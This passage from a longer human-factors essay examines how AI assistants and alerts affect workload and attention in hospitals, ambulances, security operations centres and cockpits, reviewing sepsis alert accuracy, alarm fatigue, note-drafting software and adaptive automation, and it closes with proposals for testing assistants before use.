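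A harder test would have the system give correct advice in several emergencies and then persistently wrong advice in the next. For example, it could recommend a nitrogen flow of 2 cubic metres an hour when the tank needs 5.6. The experimenters could then time how long users took to realize that the pressure was still falling. Working plant operators should take part as well as students, because operators might recognize at once that the figure was too low.

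## Alerts and checking in hospitals and emergency medicine

Most hospital alerts are false alarms, and staff have to check to find that out. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, by contrast, something had always gone wrong when the assistant gave advice. Hospitals are among the few workplaces where researchers have measured the workload of professionals who use AI in their ordinary jobs.

### Why most alerts are false

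Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill a child quickly, but few children in emergency departments have it. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reported 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits to two departments, a base rate of 0.34%.

*Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) presents models that estimate a child's chance of developing sepsis within 48 hours. According to Belfer's summary, one model, when set to catch 90% of cases, had a likelihood ratio of at least 4.7, meaning it flagged children who went on to develop sepsis at least 4.7 times as often as other children. It therefore flagged up to about 19% of children who did not develop sepsis (0.90 / 4.7).

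Suppose a department with 100,000 visits a year and a base rate of 0.34% used this model.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 306 | 19,084 | 19,390 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 80,576 | 80,610 |
| Total | 340 | 99,660 | 100,000 |

Staff would get 53 alerts a day, and one in 63 would be true. In general, with p for the base rate, s for the share of real cases the detector flags and f for the share of other cases it flags:

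share of alerts that are true = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When a condition is very rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than there are real cases. For half the alerts to be true, the model would have to flag only 0.3% of the children without sepsis instead of 19%.

The example combines the base rate from one group of hospitals with the accuracy from another, but the result is realistic. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026), the models found one child who would develop sepsis for every 45 to 68 evaluations they triggered. The same models had an area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of accuracy, above 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. It does not depend on the base rate, so when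 sepsis is rare, a model can have a very high AUC even if nearly all its alerts are false.

Sepsis is more common among adults already in hospital. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model from the medical records company Epic on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model updates its prediction throughout a stay. When they counted only each patient's highest score, 14.5% of positive predictions were correct, compared with 4% when they counted every prediction separately. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Staff deal with alerts one at a time, so the lower figures are probably closer to their experience.

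The accuracy of other systems' alerts varies widely. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, lists about 109 alerts per true case for Epic's original model, while about 27% of alerts from a system called TREWS were correct. Some of the variation comes from how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its performance differed substantially between three standard definitions. An alert that is false under all three definitions may still be useful, since a child wrongly flagged for sepsis may be seriously ill with something else.

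### Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often after exposure to many alarms. The cry-wolf effect is a similar decline in response, caused specifically by distrust after false alarms. A nurse can develop alarm fatigue even if every alarm is accurate, for example when a monitor correctly reports dozens of brief dips in oxygen that need no treatment.

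The best data on alarms come from bedside monitors, which mostly use simple thresholds instead of AI. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days across five intensive care units in San Francisco, which had 77 beds in total. Most were silent, but 187 a day were audible at each bed, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

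Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and reported in 2017 that only about one alarm in 200 needed action. The nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond, and their response time rose by about 15% with each hour of the shift. In an earlier study, the same group had found that nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

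The nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in just over one minute rather than ten, so they evidently told urgent alarms apart from the rest. A nurse who dropped everything for all 200 alarms would neglect other patients. Slow responses are therefore weak evidence of complacency. The danger is that an alarm that sounds routine may need action.

False alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed about 500 warnings of possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared. Their warnings were also far more reliable than most sepsis alerts, so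 the result may not apply to a nurse for whom only one alert in 63 is true.

Some clinicians cite frequent false positives and alert fatigue among their reasons for not accepting sepsis alert systems, according to *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of clinicians' views. Clinicians valued predictions more when a patient's data were unclear or when the alert came with a specific action. Another review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians rated 362 sepsis alerts. In that study, 30% of the nurses and 9% of the others said that an alert had changed how they managed the patient.

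Clinicians were much more likely to respond to sepsis alerts from TREWS than to alerts in previous studies. The American Medical Association's article *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* attributes this to growing trust. TREWS's higher share of true alerts may have helped earn that trust, but the hospitals that adopted it may also have differed in training and staffing from those in the earlier studies.

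### Verification burden

Verification burden is the work of checking an assistant's output before relying on it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, distinguishes it from extraneous cognitive load, a term from research on learning that means unnecessary effort caused by poor presentation.

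Suppose a sepsis alert for one child interrupts a nurse who is giving another child an injection. She has to close two windows and scroll down a page to find the first child's temperature. This is extraneous load, which a better screen would remove. Even with a perfect screen, she would still have to verify the alert by deciding whether the child's heart is racing because of sepsis or because he has a mild fever and has been crying. In practice, searching and verifying overlap, because a screen that shows the temperature beside the alert also makes verification quicker.

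If each check took a hypothetical two minutes, staff in the earlier example would spend a little over two hours on checks for each child with sepsis they found. The alert would reduce their workload only if an early diagnosis saved them more than that in later work. Checks would still take less than two hours a day across the whole department, which many hospitals would accept in order to treat a child sooner.

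Checking a draft note should be easier than checking an alert. The doctor needs a note anyway, so almost every draft has some use, and she can compare it with a conversation she has just had. But if she is not paying close attention, she can miss errors in fluent text.

None of the 21 studies in the review measured verification burden with a validated instrument. The review hypothesizes that its results partly reflect a shift from producing content to checking it, in line with Bainbridge's argument about automation. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an assistant's output and recording how long clinicians spend checking and how many errors they catch.

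### Software that drafts notes

The 21 studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* included 2,885 professionals in seven countries. Nearly half, 1,430, come from a single study. Its main burnout result is based on the 265 who answered its survey both before and after they started using the software it studied. Thirteen of the 21 studies concern ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and the review pooled results only for these. In the table, SD stands for standard deviations, and negative numbers favour the software.

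| Outcome | Studies | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure (temporal demand) | 2 | −1.46 SD | −2.81 to −0.11 | Low |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD | −2.16 to −0.42 | Moderate |
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD | −3.64 to 1.07 | Very low |
| Time spent on notes | 2 | −0.24 SD | −1.10 to 0.61 | Low |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points | −0.58 to −0.12 | Low |
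| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 | Low |

The first three rows come from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The effects on time pressure and effort are large, but both come from the same two studies, which had no control group and compared volunteers before and after they started using the software. One took place at a health system that had invested in the software's maker. The intervals are wide because the reviewers used a cautious method that allows for how hard it is to estimate variation between hospitals from only two studies.

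The review also estimated that the odds ratio for burnout in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.06 and 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply or rise. The three studies pooled for work exhaustion differ more than the review implies, because one of them tested a language model that drafts replies to patients' messages.

Two randomized trials provide stronger evidence. Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two products or work as usual. Reported task load fell by 39.9 points with the first product and 31.7 with the second. The review treats such scores as points out of 100, but researchers commonly score this four-question scale out of 400, which would make the drops 10% and 8% of the range. Writing time did not change significantly with the first product but fell by 9.5% with the second. Afshar and colleagues followed 66 practitioners for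 24 weeks and found that the software reduced a combined score for exhaustion and detachment by 0.44 points.

Most participants in the 13 studies were volunteers who adopted the software early, and most worked in American outpatient clinics. According to the review, neither trial measured whether the notes were accurate or whether patients were safer. The software probably makes documentation feel easier for people who want to use it. Some of that relief could come from checking the drafts too little, which these studies cannot rule out.

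### Alerts, guides and scans

The review found mixed results for decision support and for AI that interprets medical images, and rated the certainty of the evidence for both as very low. The table shows the workload results of the six studies.

| Tool | Who used it | Workload without the tool | Workload with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | 40 staff in a children's emergency department | 43 | 57 |
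| Mobile app for clinical guidelines | 32 children's doctors in a simulation | 11.8 (mental demand only) | 6.34 (mental demand only) |
| Guide to massive blood transfusion | 44 doctors and nurses in a simulation | 64.5 (paper guide) | 57.1 |
| Prostate MRI detection | Radiologists in one department | No figure given | No significant change |
| Suggestions during radiology reporting | Radiology trainees | No figure given | Lower, no figure given |
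| Pneumonia detection on X-rays | 12 trainees | No figure given | 1.86 on a 7-point scale |

The guideline app and the transfusion guide were tested in randomized simulations, which the review rated as having a low risk of bias. Elsewhere, though, the review calls all three decision-support studies observational. Its findings on the app also conflict, since its table reports that mental demand fell by almost half, but its discussion says the app did not lower mental workload.

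If the table is right, the two tools that lowered workload helped clinicians with a problem they already knew about. The sepsis alert interrupted them about a problem that was probably absent. This could explain why the results differ, although three studies are too few to establish it. There was also a hint in the search-and-rescue game that advice does less harm when people ask for it.

Kandaswamy and colleagues followed the introduction of the sepsis alert over six months and documented alert fatigue. The 14-point rise in workload could have come from checking, interruptions or the meetings the alert led to. Users still rated their trust in the alert at 3.8 out of 5.

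*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* examined an alert that interrupted nurses when a child's sepsis score passed a threshold and prompted staff to call a short meeting about the child. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis got their first dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, which was on the edge of statistical significance. With the alert in place, 52 of 1,114 children (4.7%) died within 30 days, compared with 45 of 741 (6.1%) before, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported.

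The department may therefore have treated children faster by giving its staff more work. But the study compared two periods between 2021 and 2024, when the pandemic and other changes could also have affected the results. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites stronger evidence for alerts from a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies. Across 19,580 patients, sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. If the alerts caused even part of that reduction, an increase in workload of this size would be worth accepting.

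The prostate tool marks areas of an MRI scan that may contain cancer. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*, observed 50 readings before one German department introduced the tool and 41 afterwards. Radiologists' reported workload and stress did not change. The whole process went from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.51). For scans that looked highly suspicious, however, the reading itself went from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes (p = 0.02). These scans may have taken longer because radiologists had to reconcile the tool's marks with their own judgement, though the scans in the later period could also have been harder.

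Experiments outside routine practice have given more favourable results. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, sixteen radiologists read old scans with and without AI. With AI, they found more of the cancers and their median time per case fell from 423 to 185 seconds. Radiologists in such an experiment have no phone calls to answer and know that their reading will not affect a patient, so they may accept the software's marks more readily. The setting alone does not explain the difference, however, because *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports a 32% reduction in radiology workload across 1,978 consecutive examinations with a different system. This does not contradict the result from Germany, since a department can have less work to do without its radiologists feeling less burdened.

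### What ambulance crews want

Ambulance crews often lack the time for a second look that routine scans allow. *From 911 to Hospital* reports interviews from June and July 2025 with 25 American emergency medical clinicians who had 1 to 35 years of experience. Nine were paramedics and 16 were emergency medical technicians, who have less training.

Nineteen of the 25 expected the caller's information to be distorted by the time the dispatcher relayed it to them. One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Another described hearing on the radio that a patient was unresponsive and seconds later reading that the patient was having seizures. Crews have to prepare for both possibilities while driving. On the scene, some get tunnel vision and miss other information. At the hospital, crews often have to rely on memory for what they found, what they did and why someone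 called.

They need their eyes and hands for almost all their equipment as well as for the patient, which may explain why 15 of the 25 feared AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. Four thought it would take too long to use, especially if they had to check its answers against another source. Nineteen worried about its accuracy. Eleven were concerned about losing control over decisions, and one paramedic feared that crews would become "bodies that move other bodies around".

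Clinicians in the study suggested eleven uses for AI. Some were for record-keeping, such as transcribing speech or noting when someone gave a drug. Others would help with the next step, by tracking progress through a protocol, calculating a dose or interpreting a heart trace. The clinicians also wanted answers to medical questions, help with diagnosis and drafts of their reports. Few of the suggestions applied to arriving at the scene or first meeting the patient. The researchers say at one point that clinicians rarely imagined using AI for assessment and treatment on the scene, but their table lists ten of the eleven uses under that stage.

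The interviewers asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate. Such an AI would need no checking, so the wish list does not show which tools the clinicians would want if they had to verify the output. If they did, transcription would probably lose the least usefulness, because the crew can correct the record after the emergency. A suggested diagnosis would lose much more, because someone has to judge it before treating the patient.

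One suggestion is to have the AI check the clinician's choice of drug and dose, instead of having the clinician check the AI's. Because errors are rare, most warnings could still be false alarms. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 doses are wrong, and that the tool catches 95% of these errors and questions 1% of correct doses. It would raise about twelve warnings per 1,000 doses, of which about two would be justified. That may be tolerable, because rereading a label takes only a few seconds.

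### From routine care to mass casualties

The transfusion study most closely resembles a resuscitation. Clinicians managing simulated trauma patients reported a workload 7.4 points lower with the electronic guide than with a paper one. This is evidence that a well-designed tool can help when demand is high, at least in a simulation where no patient is at risk. The comparison with paper also doesn't show whether the tool is better than an experienced team leader who needs no guide.

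The findings about draft notes apply less directly to resuscitation. A doctor in a clinic can correct a draft after the patient leaves, but a resuscitation team has no time to read one while treating the patient. The software would also have to follow several people talking at once over alarms. A draft could still help the team reconstruct events for the next hospital, provided someone checks it before anyone acts on it.

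Dangerous conditions are more common among mass casualties than among ordinary patients, so a larger share of a detector's alerts would be true if its error rates stayed the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 casualties have dangerous internal bleeding and that a detector has the same error rates as the sepsis model. It would flag 18 of the 20 and about 15 of the other 80, so more than half of its alerts would be true. But pain and fear also raise the heart rate, and a detector tuned on ordinary patients might make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged twice as many people, 18 of 49 alerts would be true. Staff would also get all 49 alerts at about the same time, close to the number that the children's department in the earlier example would get in a whole day.

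Staff also have less time to check alerts. Two minutes spent checking an alert is a small part of the 102 minutes that children with sepsis waited for antibiotics, but a patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait that long. Staff would have to act on the alert unchecked or ignore it, and they would probably choose based on how useful such alerts had been on ordinary shifts. A nurse who has dismissed 62 false alerts in a quiet month has learned to dismiss them, which could be the wrong response on a day when most alerts are true.

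## What good integration consists of

A hospital that cannot make its sepsis alerts more accurate can still change when they appear, who gets them and how much they explain. These choices determine how well an assistant fits into the operator's work, whatever its accuracy. Designers can vary at least five properties independently: when messages appear, who takes the initiative, how much the assistant explains, how tasks pass between operator and software, and what happens when the operator's attention is fixed on the wrong thing.

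### Holding messages until a break

An interruption halfway through a calculation can make someone forget the several things they are holding in mind, but it does little damage once they have written down the result. In a 2006 experiment by Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan, people interrupted in the middle of simple computer tasks took 3% to 27% longer than people interrupted between tasks, and made twice as many errors. An assistant could therefore hold its messages until the operator finishes a step. In a crisis, however, a late message could lead to someone being harmed, which was not a risk in this experiment.

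Airlines have decades of experience with a similar policy. In 1974 an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed short of the runway at Charlotte in fog, after the crew had chatted during the approach. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed a series of such accidents and in 1981 adopted what pilots call the sterile flight deck rule. The current text, in eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties*, bars crews from duties that are not required for the safe operation of the aircraft. It applies during taxi, take-off and landing, and in all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Forbidden duties include ordering galley supplies and pointing out sights to passengers. In the Federal Register (1981), the US government's official journal, the FAA argued that an unnecessary duty at a busy time could keep a pilot from lowering the landing gear. Some commenters thought the rule would be too hard to enforce,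 but the FAA disagreed.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends on altitude and phase of flight, which everyone on board can know, rather than on an estimate of how busy the pilots are. A cockpit assistant could use the same trigger. Control rooms and hospitals have no equivalent of 10,000 feet, so a designer there would need a substitute, such as the number of active alarms.

The rule also distinguishes activities only by whether they concern safety. It would not have helped Flight 401, because checking whether the nose wheel had locked was a safety matter. Under such a rule, an assistant that comments only on the emergency could send any number of messages.

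The worst outcome of holding messages is that the operator does not get the one that matters. SKYbrary's *Sterile Flight Deck* quotes a definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization that makes an exception for anything critical to safety, but someone has to recognize what is critical. In July 1995 a passenger door came off an ATR airliner at 600 feet, just after take-off. The flight attendant beside it had heard it leaking but did not think of calling the pilots, because the sterile period had begun. When investigators asked what she would have called about, she named a fire or a problem passenger. The FAA had warned in 1988 that this kind of hesitation could be more dangerous than the distractions the rule prevents. To address it, Japan Airlines gave its attendants a list of reasons to call, including smoke, leaks and abnormal noises, and told them to call even if they were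 unsure.

Software that holds messages has to make the same judgement. Holding a message makes sense if

p × d × t < c

Here p is the probability that the message is urgent, d is the harm per minute of delay if it is, t is the minutes until the next break, and c is the harm done by interrupting now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message has a 2% chance of being urgent, that each minute of delay creates ten minutes of extra work if it is urgent, and that an interruption adds 15 seconds of work. Each minute of waiting then adds an expected 12 seconds of work, so the software should hold the message if a break is due within 75 seconds and otherwise interrupt.

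In a crisis, an assistant that holds messages until the operator is free can wait a very long time. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures for their fault messages, and an assistant waiting for them to finish would have been silent throughout. A system that holds messages therefore needs a maximum delay and a list of warnings that it always delivers immediately. It should also show that it is holding messages, because an operator who hears nothing may conclude that nothing is wrong. Even a small counter adds to what the operator has to monitor, though less than the messages would.

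### Help on request

When an assistant gives help only on request, the operator chooses when to read it. In 2002 Daniel McFarlane compared ways of interrupting people during a computer game. Letting players choose when to deal with each interruption generally worked well, but they postponed some, so interrupting them immediately was better when a prompt response mattered most.

The longest record of professionals using a language model on request comes from a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organization's computers for signs of attack. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to make sense of what they were seeing and build up context. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the largest group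 of queries (31%) was about understanding commands, such as a line of code found on a suspect computer. Another 22% concerned writing or editing text, and 41% of the interactions were one-off. The *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, the Australian science agency involved in the research, reports that analysts preferred evidence and context that would help them make their own decisions.

The analysts averaged about seven queries each per month, although only some of them kept using the model regularly. A tool that people consult twice a week takes almost no monitoring, whereas the assistant in CAE's experiment took up a fifth of its users' viewing time. However, a log of queries cannot show what the analysts missed because they never asked, and the study covered only one organization. It shows that professionals find uses for help on request, but not that such help improves the handling of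 an attack.

Some evidence suggests that analysts should also help produce the output. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI agent in a security operations centre, describes a separate experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model wrote summaries together, the analysts could save effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. However, people who ask for an answer may still not check it. Over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

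The main objection to help on request is that people ask about what already has their attention. The crew of Flight 401 might have asked an assistant how to free a jammed light fitting, but they had no reason to ask about their altitude. Asking also requires free hands or a free voice, and a paramedic may have neither during a resuscitation. It seems sensible for the operator to request diagnoses, procedures and explanations, and for the assistant to volunteer only short warnings about things the operator appears to be neglecting. No experiment described so far has tested this combination.

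### When an explanation is worth reading

An explanation is worth including only if it saves the operator more time on checking than it takes to read. It is more useful when it points to evidence that the operator can verify independently. Suppose an assistant at Three Mile Island had reported that the relief valve was probably stuck open. If it had added that the pipe behind the valve was hot, the operators would have needed two seconds to read this and would have known which reading to check. An account of how the software had weighted 40 sensors might have taken half a minute to read, and the operators could not have checked the weights.

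The largest body of evidence on explanations comes from ordinary decisions, such as classifying images and predicting house prices. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies to see whether it mattered if participants learned the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 studies provided this "outcome feedback".

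The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. A positive number means that the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Conditions | Results pooled | Average | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

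Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when an explanation is a sign of a good answer. Without feedback, a person who reads many plausible explanations can't find out which ones accompanied mistakes. This account is reasonable, but the figures support it only tentatively. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. No study varied only feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

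The number can be negative even when the AI helps people. If a person gets 70% of cases right alone, the AI gets 85%, and together they get 80%, the combination counts as a failure because the AI did better alone, even though the person improved by ten percentage points. The reanalysis therefore cannot show that explanations without feedback do harm, and it did not measure workload.

A 2024 review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir found that showing operators more of an automated system's reasoning tended to improve their situation awareness and performance in safety-critical tasks without raising workload. Such experiments usually use compact displays designed in advance, so the result may not apply to paragraphs of generated text.

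If feedback is important, it will be hard to provide during a crisis. Someone who adjusts a nitrogen valve can watch the pressure respond within minutes, but a nurse may not learn until the next day whether a child had sepsis, and a security analyst who dismisses an alert may never learn that the attack was real. Operators would have to get most of their feedback beforehand by working through old cases with known outcomes, including some where the assistant gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

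### Who switches the automation on

An assistant that can carry out tasks as well as comment on them raises the question of who decides when it should take one over. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators had flown about 2,600 hours on average, and each completed four ten-minute sessions of a computer task that imitates cockpit work. They had to turn off warning lights, respond to radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and manage the fuel in two tanks.

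Software estimated the pilot's workload from its knowledge of the scenario. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would help most, and when it fell below a lower limit, the software picked a task to give back. Using two limits keeps a task from switching back and forth, as it could with a single limit if automating the task lowered workload below the limit and returning it raised workload above the limit again. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80% on three tasks and 85% on the tracking task, so handing over every task was not always wise.

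In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the software made the change and the pilot could not overrule it. In half the sessions of each kind, the pilots also had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the two limits, and let them adjust how the software made its decisions.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload (p = 0.002) and that pilots did best without it when handovers were voluntary. Their published averages do not match these conclusions. The team reversed the sign of some scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, and the table below restores the original signs.

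| Measure (higher is better except for workload) | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
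| Anticipation (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The pilots rated their workload practically the same with the panel as without it (p = 0.765). Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the displays. Both averages were better with the panel, although the report's text describes them as worse.

The main result comes from a statistical method that combines the ten measures into fewer components. The direction of such a component is arbitrary, so a test on it can show that two displays differed but not which was more demanding. Vogl and colleagues may have misread the direction, or the signs in their table may be wrong. Either way, the study is not good evidence for hiding information from pilots.

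To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the screen at intervals and asked the pilots what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. On average, pilots anticipated events much better with the panel but understood the situation slightly less well. Vogl and colleagues write that anticipation was also better without the panel, but their averages show the opposite.

The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. Pilots who made the decision themselves scored 0.84 on understanding and 69 on the radio task, compared with 0.64 and 44 when the software decided. However, one of the questions about understanding asked which tasks had recently been automated, and pilots who had made those changes themselves should remember them better. These pilots did slightly worse on questions about what was on the screen at that moment (0.56 compared with 0.64). Letting pilots decide did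 not significantly change their workload ratings, so the extra decisions do not seem to have been much of a burden.

Pilots in the voluntary sessions also spent about half as much time watching the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since the automation was designed to perform imperfectly. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

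A voluntary handover requires an operator who is conscious, paying attention and able to spare a second. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, because a pilot who has passed out cannot agree to a handover. The system acts only at the last moment and then returns control, so it rarely takes over from a pilot who was in control of the situation. An assistant that takes over tasks whenever it estimates that someone is busy will take over far more often, and on weaker evidence.

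### Automation that adapts by itself

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's state. It should prevent clumsiness because it can help most when demand is highest. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that it lowered workload by about 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75). At that size, the average person with adaptive automation would report less workload than about 69% of people without it. Johnson also reports moderate gains in performance and smaller ones in safety, with the best results when the operator's state triggered the change.

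The meta-analysis is hard to rely on. It does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check the calculation. Two studies it cites for lower workload are missing from its references. In the methods section, Johnson promises statistics on how much the results varied between studies, but the text never gives them. Two links in the reference list carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, which suggests that Johnson found at least those references with its help. This would not make the numbers wrong, but it is another reason to want the list of studies.

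The comparison is also ambiguous, even if every number is right. Some studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation, while others compared it with no automation. In the second group, workload could have fallen because software did part of the job, whether or not it adapted. A designer choosing between fixed and adaptive automation needs the first comparison, which Johnson does not report separately.

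A system that changes by itself can also surprise its users. The autopilot on Flight 401 switched from holding altitude to holding pitch, and the crew kept acting as if it were still holding altitude. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such "automation surprises" among airline pilots, who often found that a flight computer had changed mode without their direct instruction. The pilots understood the flight correctly until the automation changed, and nothing outside the cockpit showed them that their understanding was now wrong.

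If high workload triggers a change in adaptive automation, the change comes when the operator is least likely to notice it. Johnson warns that people who do not expect an adaptation may fail to take over when they need to, because they assume the automation is handling the problem. The system can announce each change, but each announcement gives the operator another message to deal with at a busy time.

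The same problem arises when software rearranges a screen. An experienced operator knows where to look for a pressure reading, and a layout that changes with the situation makes that knowledge useless. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis based on a literature review and interviews with eight operators, recommends that oil and gas interfaces adapt only in limited and predictable ways. Important items should stay in place, and operators should keep control over the interface as well as the process. Six designers tried out these principles in a workshop, but nobody has tested them in a working control room. Reserving one part of the screen for changing content would be a simple way to follow the principles.

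### Breaking a tunnel

An operator whose attention has tunneled may not notice a well-timed warning, a voluntary handover, an announced change of mode or an extra alarm. Dehais and colleagues therefore tried a countermeasure that, for a few seconds, replaces the display the operator is staring at with the information they need. This removes what was holding their attention and puts the information where they are already looking.

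An early version of the countermeasure was meant for pilots who keep trying to land at a fogbound airport when they should turn back. In 2003 Dehais, Catherine Tessier and Laurent Chaudron tested it in a flight simulator. The countermeasure removed the instrument the pilot was focused on and showed a short message about the weather in its place. Most pilots who got such messages gave up the landing. In the later work on conflicts with automation, operators who had the countermeasure were better able to turn their attention to the source of the conflict.

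These experiments support the idea, but they were small, and the researchers knew in advance what the operator ought to notice. Software in a real cockpit would first have to distinguish tunneling from concentration. An eye tracker can measure how long a surgeon looks at a bleeding artery, for example, but not whether she should look away, and blanking her screen at the wrong moment could kill the patient. A cautious system would act only if the operator had looked at one display for an unusually long time and an urgent event elsewhere had gone unanswered. It should also be unable to remove anything the operator is using for manual control.

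The method works only on things that software can hide. On Flight 401 the crew's attention was on a plastic light fitting, which software could not have hidden. Removing a display also would not help a doctor who is looking at all the right readings but has settled on the wrong diagnosis. A message that contradicts the diagnosis, such as a note that the patient's temperature does not fit it, might help more.

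The content of the interruption probably matters as much as its form. The controller in Miami who saw 900 feet on his radar asked the crew how things were coming along, and they answered only that. If he had read out the altitude, they could have compared it with the 2,000 feet they expected. The replacement message should be as specific as an altitude reading, and short enough to take in before the display returns.

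### Testing an assistant before use

No experiment described so far had all the features a buyer would want. CAE's experiment had high demand and eye tracking but no experienced operators. Vogl and colleagues tested professional pilots with imperfect automation, but on a desktop task with little at stake. A better test would take an assistant's future users, let them practise until reading its messages becomes routine, then give them emergencies in a realistic simulator.

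The test should cover both quiet periods and peak demand, because clumsy automation shows up as a difference between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators miss one of 20 events in quiet periods with or without the assistant, and that at peak demand they miss four without it and seven with it. Averaged over both periods, they miss 2.5 events without the assistant and 4 with it. That difference of 1.5 understates the problem, which is the three extra events missed at peak demand.

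At each level of demand, operators should work without the assistant, with an assistant that is right and with one that is wrong. The errors should resemble those the assistant makes in practice, including outdated advice, omitted steps and failures to warn. False alarms should be about as common as they will be in real use, because an assistant that gives none in the simulator will seem more useful than it is. The first error each operator encounters is the most informative, because people become suspicious afterwards. It should come after enough correct advice for the operator to build up trust.

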